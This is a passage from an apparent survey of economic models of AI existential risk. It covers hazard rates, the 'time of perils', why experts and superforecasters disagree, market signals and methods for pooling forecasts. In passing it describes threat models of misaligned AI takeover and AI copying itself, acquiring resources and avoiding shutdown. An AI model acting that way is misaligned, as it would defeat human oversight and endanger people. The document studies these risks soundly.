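The two dangers contribute equally to the total hazard, at 0.69 each. If a company moves at half speed, the first contribution doubles, because every AI model stays in use for twice as long, but the second doesn't change. If the company learned nothing about safety in the extra time, the total would rise to 2.08 and the probability of catastrophe to 87.5%. In this model, slowing down reduces risk only if the company uses the extra time to make enough progress on safety.

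Gan also tries lower starting points of 25%, 10% and 5%. In support, he cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and the survey medians of 5% to 10%. But Samotsvety's estimate covers most of a century and allows for such AI never arriving. A 25% risk implies an average hazard of 0.03% a month over 78 years and 1.6% a month over 18 months, about fifty times as much. Using Samotsvety's estimate for the takeoff is reasonable only if the takeoff is sure to happen before 2100 and all the risk falls within it.

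Replacing the 75% with either survey median does not work in every version of the model. Gan's results on how productive safety research must be stay the same, because he lowers the permitted hazard in proportion. But in the version about competing companies, he sets the parameter for how much finishing early improves a company's chance of winning the market so that each company puts half its computing power into research. No value of this parameter produces that behaviour if the full-speed probability is below about 11.8%, as both medians are.

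### After the forecast's end date

A forecast "by 2100" does not cover the risk after 2100, but a model whose integral runs to infinity needs an assumption about it. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the cumulative hazard stays finite. A constant hazard adds the same amount every year, so extinction eventually becomes certain. If the hazard is high for a while and then disappears, the total stops growing. Writers on existential risk call such a period a "time of perils".

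The same cumulative probability can fit either future. All five hazards in this table give roughly a 10% chance of extinction in the first century.

| Shape of the hazard | Survival to year 100 | Survival to year 200 | Survival to year 1,000 | Survival forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off risk today | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Constant for a century, then zero | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Halves every 20 years | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
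| Constant forever | 90% | 81% | 35% | 0% |
| Rises in a straight line from zero | 90% | 66% | 0.003% | 0% |

A falling hazard does not always leave a chance of surviving indefinitely. Growiec and Prettner mention the case in which the probability of surviving to time t is 1/t. The hazard is then also 1/t, which falls too slowly to prevent eventual extinction, although the expected time to extinction is infinite.

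The hazard after the first century matters less when the discount rate is higher. In the earlier example with Ord's estimate and the Stern Review's rate of 0.1%, ending the hazard after a century reduced the loss from 51% to 9.5%. With ρ at 3%, it reduces the loss only from 3.4% to 3.2%.

Gan's 75% depends on a similar assumption. He counts hazard only until AI surpasses the top experts, because such an AI, if people still control it, could help align its successors. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country and assumes that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either one finishes. If a company instead kept its final model running without improving it, the hazard from operating that model would start at 0.60 a month and fall by 8.3% a month as safety research continued. Even though the hazard keeps falling, it would add about 6.9 to the cumulative hazard over the following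 years, so the chance of lasting survival after a successful takeoff would be about one in a thousand. If all computing power went into safety research, that chance would be about 8%.

### Whether the dangerous period will end

The time of perils matters most in arguments that give future generations full weight. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, describes the view that human extinction would be extremely bad because the future may hold vast value, so even a small reduction in the probability of extinction matters. People who hold this view often also believe that the risk is high. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and argues that believing the risk is high tends to weaken this view.

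A simple version shows why. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth w, nobody discounts the future, and every century carries the same extinction risk, r. The value of the future is

w(1 − r)/r

If humanity faces a constant extinction risk r per century and each century it survives is worth w, the expected value of the future is 49w when r is 2% and only 4w when r is 20%. Removing all the risk in the present century, while leaving later centuries unchanged, prevents an extinction that would have happened with probability r. A future in which humanity survives the present century is worth w/r, including that century. The benefit is therefore r × w/r = w, the value of one century, however high the risk. A pessimist sees a larger danger to remove but expects humanity to die out sooner afterwards, and these two effects cancel.

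The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000w, and removing this century's risk is worth 200w. If this century's risk is 2%, removing it is worth 20w. Higher risk estimates therefore strengthen the case for reducing risk, but only because the model assumes that later centuries are much safer. Thorstad doubts that this assumption is justified.

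One possible answer comes from growth theory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe two ways in which progress can end a dangerous period: it can produce technical solutions, and it can make people rich enough to pay for safety. Both depend on how society responds. Growiec and Prettner note that a failure to coordinate could prevent spending on safety, and that the fixed-goal AI they describe would never begin such spending. New inventions may also create dangers faster than higher consumption does, in which case a society rich enough to pay for safety may still have no solution to buy.

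*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that total risk would probably stop rising after superintelligence is created, either because the catastrophe had happened or because the AI could prevent all others. This fits a one-off δ, but it assumes that an AI that is safe at first stays safe. The tournament's superforecasters did not seem to expect the danger to end quickly, since they placed most of the extinction risk after 2100.

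Clancy found that the experts' yearly risk from engineered pandemics fell sharply after 2050. But a forecaster may give a low probability for late in the century because something else could happen first. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy therefore adjusts the forecasts for the chance that humanity has already gone extinct or that transformative AI has arrived. He uses the forecast for economic growth above 15% in a year as a proxy for transformative AI, but concedes that this probably does not reflect what the superforecasters believe.

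Someone who shares Thorstad's doubts can still give some probability to the danger being temporary. In the example with a 20% risk, a 1% chance that the risk in later centuries is only 0.1% per century raises the benefit of removing this century's risk from w to about 3w. A sceptic can reply that 0.1% per century is extraordinarily low for a technologically advanced civilisation. If the later risk were 1% per century, the benefit would be 20w even if the time of perils were certain to end, and a 1% chance of its ending would add only about a fifth of w.

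Most of the economic models discount the future too heavily for this dispute to affect their results much. At a discount rate of 3% a year, and with constant wellbeing, everything after the first century accounts for about 5% of total value. At 0.1%, the share is 90%, so the assumption about risk after the forecast period can affect the results more than the forecast itself.

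## Why AI experts and forecasters give such different numbers

Whichever form of risk a model uses, it needs a probability, and AI experts and superforecasters, the groups researchers ask most often, disagree about it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' (3% against 0.38%), and their median for a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity was almost six times as high (12% against 2.13%). The Institute has been investigating why ever since. The reason matters to modellers because only some explanations would justify setting one group's numbers aside.

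### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They included superforecasters, well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists who study existential risk at think tanks. Eighty-eight superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction from AI.

According to Hadshar, participants worked through four stages. They refined their individual forecasts in teams, and each team wrote up the main arguments its members had raised. The organisers gave prizes for good written reasons, so participants had a motive to persuade others as well as to predict.

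The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Participants scored higher when their predictions were closer to what those groups actually said. The method assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth, and that the best way to predict a careful forecaster's answer is to work out one's own carefully.

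Answers also varied widely within each group. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, gives the quartiles. The middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%, so at least a quarter of the experts gave a lower probability than the median superforecaster. The middle half of the superforecasters' answers ran from almost zero to 1%.

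Months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. The people with the best reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates. The median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, which reduces the gap between the groups from a factor of eight to less than three. But the top fifth of experts was only five people. The superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting each other, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts together, so a high score may partly measure how well they know one another.

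Superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously even though they gave catastrophe a low probability. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share.

### A structured debate

Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned specialists. Members of the two groups argued on an online forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median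 sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The team defined this as extinction or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which machines control billions of surviving people, which would count in the large survey of AI researchers.

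| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower risk than the least worried member of the concerned group. The two groups converged slightly, but little of that came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The 20% is not suitable as an expert estimate in a model, because the team chose participants for holding opposed views. The study's evidence is about persuasion, and the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), presents it as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

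The team also asked participants for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

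Good cruxes are scarce for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster's possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the present one. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 25% gives some reassuring event a 20% chance, and would move to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it did not. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. If a sceptic gives the event the same 20% chance, and would remain the less worried of the two whatever happened, the expected gap between their forecasts equals the present gap. Learning whether the event happens can be expected to narrow the gap only if they now disagree about how likely the event is. The groups mostly agreed about the near future, so events before 2030 could not settle much of their disagreement.

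### Selection of the experts

People who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to study its dangers than people who think the danger is imaginary, so a panel of AI risk specialists will tend to report high numbers even if the arguments for the danger are weak. About 42% of the tournament's experts, across all fields, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

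Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, shows how much opinions vary with a person's line of work. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
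| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

Field sorts the answers into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people can switch off. The other sees future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. The camps are only tendencies, because the analysis links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that threshold one belief explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and the response rate was 10%.

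Members of the "tool" camp also knew less about AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Field concludes that explaining such concepts better might help. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about them, so the worry could lead to the knowledge. The structured debate is a better test. The sceptics in it spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and moved by 0.02 percentage points. Arguments do move some people, and a third of the audience at Harvard moved to a higher range in one evening. But a self-selected audience is quite different from a group of experienced forecasters who had already considered the question.

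Selection cannot explain the whole gap. Most of the AI researchers in the large 2023 survey had not chosen safety as their field, and their median was still 5%, though for a broader event than extinction. Some forecasters are also closer to the experts than to the superforecasters. In March 2026, Growiec and Prettner found a probability of about 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 on Metaculus, a website that aggregates its users' predictions. AI contributed about 3 percentage points of this, which matches the estimate of the AI experts in the tournament. Samotsvety's estimate for a misaligned AI takeover is higher, at 25%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the forecasting community also attracts people who worry about existential risk. That might explain the Metaculus and Samotsvety figures, but it would make the superforecasters' low estimates harder to explain.

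Selection is most severe in lists of individual p(doom) figures, because they include only people who are well known and willing to state a number. Growiec and Prettner draw on a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Grey and Segerie draw on the same list, but the two pairs report different figures for the same people.

| Person | Growiec and Prettner | Grey and Segerie |
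|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | almost 100% | 99.9% |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | above 80% | above 80% |
| Paul Christiano | about 50% | 46% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | about 50% | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | 10–30% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | 20% |
| Yann LeCun | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Hinton's 50%, spread from the end of 2026 to 2100, is a hazard of 0.94% a year, while his 10% is 0.14%. A modeller could therefore get rates almost seven times apart from one person's public remarks. Some people give a wide range rather than a single number, such as Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, who has given 5–50%. People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a p(doom) of 15% as optimistic, but Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times smaller.

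### Different base rates

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, or how often similar events have happened before, and adjust it for the case at hand. In the structured debate, the groups started from different base rates. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of a widespread species is unlikely. The concerned group started from the spread of humans across the continents, when large mammals died out on most of them. That history suggests a higher risk if AI amounts to the arrival of a more intelligent species.

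Two groups that start with different estimates can keep disagreeing however much evidence they share. The sceptics' final median of 0.12% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 832, and the concerned group's 20% to odds of 1 to 4. Suppose both groups see evidence that they agree multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. The sceptics' odds rise to about 1 to 83, or 1.2%, and the concerned group's to 10 to 4, or 71%. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 70, even though they interpreted the evidence identically. For the groups to reach their final medians while agreeing about all the evidence, their initial odds would have had to differ by a factor of about 200.

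However, they disagreed about some of the evidence. Concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics mostly wanted a demonstration. The sceptics also did more than project humanity's record of survival forward. The estimate of natural extinction risk mentioned earlier, below one in 870,000 a year, implies a risk of less than 0.01% by 2100. The median superforecaster's estimate for AI was 0.38%, more than forty times as high.

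Of the explanations considered here, this one best fits the failure to converge, but a modeller can't tell from it which history to use. Each group also said it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. That may be a sensible use of other people's judgement or conformity, and Rosenberg and colleagues could not separate the two.

### Different views of AI's pace

Superforecasters' expectation of slower progress explains only part of the gap, which shrinks but remains when both groups assume the same arrival date for AGI. Among those who answered the tournament's follow-up survey, the experts' estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters' (2% against 0.225%). It was six times as high when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, and three times as high (3% against 1%) when they instead assumed that world output would grow by more than 15% in some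 year before then.

Superforecasters did underestimate AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four were about AI's performance on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

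| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four questions were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, because the same surprise affected all four, namely that language models improved faster than expected. Experts have also underestimated AI progress. Grey and Segerie recount that machine-learning researchers surveyed in mid-2022 thought AI was years from writing a high-school history essay, which ChatGPT could do within months.

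A forecaster can be wrong about the pace of AI without being wrong about its danger. Correcting only the superforecasters' timelines could raise their estimate from 0.225% to about 1%, the figure they gave assuming AGI by 2070, but that is still half of the experts' 2%. Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and neither group's individual members beat a simple extrapolation of trends. Accuracy also showed no significant correlation with views on long-run risk, so the results so far are no guide to which group to believe about 2100.

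By 2026 the two groups nearly agreed on whether and when AGI would arrive. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public. In spring 2026 the median superforecaster gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, the same as the experts, and expected it in 2047 instead of 2050. According to the Institute, superforecasters also expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

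The remaining disagreement is about how quickly capable AI becomes dangerous. In the structured debate, both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that killing people in remote places would stay difficult. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would acquire goals that lead to extinction, and how well society would respond.

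The gap narrows as the period lengthens. In the tournament, the experts' estimate of extinction risk was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. In the debate, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics when the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or wellbeing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this agreement after an interview with Ezra Karger, one of the organisers.

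The agreement comes too late to matter in most growth models. If ρ is 3%, a year of wellbeing in 2450 has about three millionths of the weight of a year today, so a planner who believes the sceptics can almost ignore what happens then. If ρ is 0.1%, a year in 2450 has 65% of the weight of a year today, and the two groups' views would imply much more similar policies.

### The panel's 2026 risk figures

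In May and June 2026 the panel's experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their median estimates under two assumptions about AI progress. If progress is slow, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by then. The last column converts each probability for 2100 into a constant hazard rate.

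| Experts and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 panel, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.14% |
| 2022 tournament, no assumption | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.16% |

In the panellists' forecasts, rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. This may be because faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, a point on which optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything on this scale happened.

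The tournament's experts, who were not asked to assume any rate of progress, gave a higher figure for 2100 than the new panel gives for rapid progress. The new panel is a different and broader group of experts, so the difference doesn't show that expert concern has fallen since 2022. It does suggest that the choice of panel can affect the estimate as much as some changes in the technology. Superforecasters sometimes give higher estimates than experts. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with the experts' 62%.

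### Weak incentives

Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasters must wait a long time to learn how accurate they were and good short-run indicators of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

Extinction adds a difficulty of its own, because nobody would be left to collect a reward or suffer a penalty. Suppose a website uses a logarithmic score, and a forecaster believes the risk is p but reports q. If points are worth something only to survivors, the expected reward is

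(1 − p) · ln(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 0 whatever p is. Someone who believes in a 20% risk does best by reporting none. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that Metaculus predictions are probably too optimistic for this reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor think scoring pushes estimates up. A logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster should lean towards the higher end of the plausible range. That is good advice for forecasting a pandemic or a war, but not for extinction, because no forecaster would be left to penalize.

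Neither effect explains the gap well. The tournament's superforecasters and experts faced the same rules, and reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting other participants' answers, which gives nobody a reason to be optimistic. Metaculus users estimated a higher risk than the superforecasters did, even though their incentives favour low answers. Perhaps superforecasters respond more strongly to points than experts do, but no study here tested this. Weak incentives are a better reason to distrust all the numbers a little than to prefer one group's.

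### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, and all three fail for AI extinction. The usual way is to look at past cases, as an insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles the creation of a superintelligent machine. A forecaster can also use a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of technology and politics. The third way is personal judgement, which an outsider can trust only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions.

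They then argue that no record of ordinary forecasts could show whether someone routinely turns one-in-a-million risks into 1% risks. Suppose one forecaster reported the true probability of every event, and another did the same but never went below 1%. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for a logarithmic score to reveal who was better.

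The argument is strong, but it matters less for these models than for tiny risks in general. A planner whose break-even risk is 4.9% needs to know whether δ is nearer 1% or 10%, and gains nothing from distinguishing 1% from one in a million. The number of forecasts needed to detect a floor, the lowest probability a forecaster will give, scales with the inverse fourth power of that floor. A 10% floor would therefore show up after roughly ten thousand forecasts, which is still far more than the 38 questions resolved so far.

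One reader of the essay replied that the uncertainty also applies to its own claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, which is a confident claim about the same unpredictable future. They advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to part of this is that the burden of proof falls on people who want the state to restrict others' freedom. Those people must defend their high estimates, while nobody is proposing restrictions based on low ones.

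That answer belongs to political philosophy and does not apply to a growth model. Jones's planner has no default option, and underestimating the risk can lead to extinction, while overestimating it sacrifices growth. Leaving the risk out of the model amounts to estimating it at zero. Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, avoids part of the problem by solving for the highest acceptable risk, though someone still has to judge whether the real risk is above or below that level.

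Narayanan and Kapoor add that anyone who insists on using the numbers should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research found trained forecasters more accurate than specialists. But on the tournament questions that have resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the superforecasters did worse on AI, which weakens that advice.

Another reader raised a more serious objection for modellers, that "no mitigation" has no clear meaning for AI. The idea makes sense for an asteroid, which would pose a risk if people did nothing. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Jones's δ₀ is the risk without mitigation, a condition that could never occur, so it may be impossible to estimate.

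*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes quantifying the risk with a lower and an upper value instead of a single number. Suppose one face of a die has a star, two do not, and nobody has seen the other three. The lower value for rolling a star is 1/6, because one face certainly has one, and the upper value is 4/6, because up to four faces could. CSET calls these values belief and plausibility, and argues that this kind of ignorance is the main uncertainty in AI risk. Economists can run a growth model with each value. If the best action is the same both times, the missing knowledge doesn't affect the decision, but the two values for AI may be so far apart that this rarely happens.

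### Interest rates and share prices

Financial markets offer estimates from people with money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that both people who expect to be much richer and people who expect to be dead have less reason to save. Less saving means higher real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In the simplest model, the real rate is

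r = ρ + h + γg

where g is the expected growth of consumption. The authors confirm the link with growth using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of inflation expectations covering 89.

The equation also shows why a modeller cannot infer h from the interest rate. At γ = 2, a rise of one percentage point in the rate could mean an extra hazard of 1% a year, extra growth of 0.5% a year, or some mixture. A modeller might therefore infer from high rates that investors expect transformative AI, but not whether they expect it to be safe. Chow and colleagues recommend a more modest use of interest rates, which is to forecast when transformative AI will arrive.

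Most of the disputed hazards are too small to detect in interest rates. The tournament's median extinction forecasts imply a hazard of 0.005% a year for superforecasters and 0.039% for AI experts. If all investors switched from the first view to the second, the real interest rate would rise by about 0.03 percentage points. A 20% risk spread from now to 2100 would add 0.3 points, which ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide. Only a large risk in the near future would be noticeable. For example, a 20% risk within ten years would add 2.2 points. Low rates are therefore some evidence that investors do not expect a risk that large and that soon, but they are not evidence of whether superforecasters or experts are right.

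Markets have one advantage over tournaments, which is that an investor who expects extinction can profit before it happens by borrowing money and spending it now. But prices reflect what investors have thought about, and many may never have considered AI extinction.

Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. Expected extinction lowers share prices. Expected growth increases future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, so even good news about AI could raise or lower share prices.

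### Language models

Language models are the newest source of estimates, and their estimates seem to vary the least. Kauk questioned 241 models in November 2026. Their median estimate was 10%, and their estimates varied only a fifth as much as those of the AI researchers. The newer half of the models varied even less than the older half. In 88% of answers, the models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

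This agreement is weak evidence because the models' training data probably included published surveys. If the models' errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, all 241 together would provide about as much information as two independent estimates. Their 10% also matches Ord's figure and one of the medians from the researchers' survey, which we would expect if the models were repeating what people had written.

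Two of the findings are harder to explain as models repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risks, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their best estimates but raised the upper end of their stated uncertainty. Kauk allows that better models might have some information about their own abilities, but they might equally have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk or had similar training in how to discuss it. One test would be to train models on text without any published estimates and see whether they still answered 10%.

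## Combining conflicting estimates into one parameter

Most of the models take a single value of δ or h, so a modeller with conflicting estimates has to choose one or combine them. The usual ways of combining them can give very different answers. For example, an invented panel of ten people might estimate the one-off risk of using an advanced AI, with nine saying 1% and one saying 90%.

| Method | Combined risk |
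|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 1% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 2.0% |
| Mean | 9.9% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 1% means odds of 1/99 and 90% means odds of 9. The geometric mean multiplies the ten odds together and takes the tenth root:

[(1/99)⁹ × 9]^(1/10) ≈ 0.0199

Converting these odds back to a probability gives 0.0199/1.0199, or 2.0%. In the one-off model with a break-even risk of 4.9%, the planner would use the AI given the median or the pooled odds, but not given the mean.

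### Why the mean suits a one-off risk

Suppose the planner thinks one member of the panel is right but does not know which. Let wᵢ be the chance that member i is right, δᵢ that member's estimate, and U the welfare of the AI future if nothing goes wrong. Expected welfare is

Σ wᵢ(1 − δᵢ) · U = (1 − Σ wᵢδᵢ) · U

Expected welfare is linear in the risk, so only the weighted mean of the estimates matters. In Jones's example, welfare is 325 without AI and 341.7 with AI if there is no catastrophe (U). If the nine optimists are right that the risk is 1%, using the AI yields 0.99 × 341.7, a gain of about 13. If the pessimist is right that the risk is 90%, it yields about 34, a loss of about 291. With equal weights on all ten estimates, expected welfare with AI is 308, which is less than 325, so the planner should decline to use it. Using the median estimate of 1% would leave out the possible loss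 of 291.

The median can also change without any change in the danger itself. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* assigns uncertainty to each of the probabilities that Carlsmith multiplied together. As that uncertainty grows, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. The product is 4%, 16%, 16% or 64%. Its median is 16%, but its mean is 25%, the same as if both steps were at 50%. If catastrophe instead happens unless two safeguards both work, the same uncertainty about each safeguard raises the median from 75% to 84% and leaves the mean at 75%.

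The mean is stable only if the steps' probabilities are independent of each other. If the same forecaster is right about both steps, so that both are unlikely or both are likely, the product is either 4% or 64%, and the mean rises to 34%.

### When one extreme answer decides

The argument for using the mean does not require equal weights, but the result in the invented example depends heavily on them. Equal weights give the pessimist a 10% chance of being right, and holding one of ten seats on a panel does not justify that figure. The planner would use the AI if the pessimist's chance of being right were below about 4.4%.

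A commenter on the online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* offers a counterexample to using the mean. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make lottery tickets a bargain. A reply describes a case with the same ten numbers in which the outlier is right, so only the reasons behind the numbers can distinguish the two cases. In the reply's example, nine people guess the chance of catching a virus with a certain genetic sequence using only the sequence's length, while the tenth has looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the Covid-19 virus.

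AI risk resembles neither case closely, because nobody can calculate the answer or look it up. A modeller can still check how much the mean depends on the extremes. According to Kauk, the AI researchers' answers to the basic survey question ranged from 0% to 100%, and about 5% were above 70%. Those answers contribute between 3.5 and 5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%. Dropping them and the lowest 5% would leave a mean of roughly 12% to 14%, still more than twice the median. On the invented panel, dropping the highest and lowest answers leaves a mean of 1%. The survey's mean is therefore high because a broad minority of researchers are worried, although their answers also cover outcomes short of extinction.

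### Pooling odds

Pooling odds gives more influence to differences between small probabilities than averaging probabilities does. If one of the nine optimists moved from 1% to one in a million, the pooled figure would fall from 2.0% to 0.8%, but the mean only from 9.9% to 9.8%. This helps if the optimist has found strong evidence of safety, but is a drawback if the optimist is careless with small numbers. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled figure zero. The researchers' survey contains answers of both 0% and 100%, so a modeller can't pool its odds without first replacing those answers. If one respondent in twenty wrote 0%, replacing the zeros with one in a million instead of one in a thousand would cut the pooled odds by 29%.

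One advantage of pooling odds is that updating on new evidence gives the same result before or after pooling. If new evidence multiplies everyone's odds of catastrophe by ten, the pooled estimate becomes 17% either way. With the mean, updating the combined 9.9% gives 52%, but updating each person's estimate and then averaging gives 18%.

A planner who believes one member is right can avoid this inconsistency by updating the weights too, instead of keeping them equal. The pessimist thought such evidence much more likely than the optimists did, so the pessimist's weight rises from 10% to 48%, and the weighted mean is then 52%. *Support for geometric pooling* describes a related result. Geometric pooling can match the conclusion of someone who treats the panel's stated probabilities as evidence and applies Bayes' rule to them, but an average with positive weights cannot, except in trivial cases.

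Pooling odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Pooling their odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. This is awkward for a modeller who needs separate probabilities of extinction, disempowerment and survival.

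Forecasting data suggest that pooling odds works better on ordinary questions. Another commenter on the essay reports that on Metaculus, averaging the logarithms of the odds, or taking the median, consistently beats averaging probabilities on yes-or-no questions. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* argues that the mean probability is under-confident because it doesn't use all the forecasters' information. For example, if two experts start at 50% and independent evidence brings each down to 25%, someone with both pieces of evidence should say 10%, but the mean and the pooled odds both give 25%.

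*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) argues that averaging probabilities can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of finding the truth. It recommends geometric pooling when people have the same information, and a method that multiplies their evidence together when each has private information.

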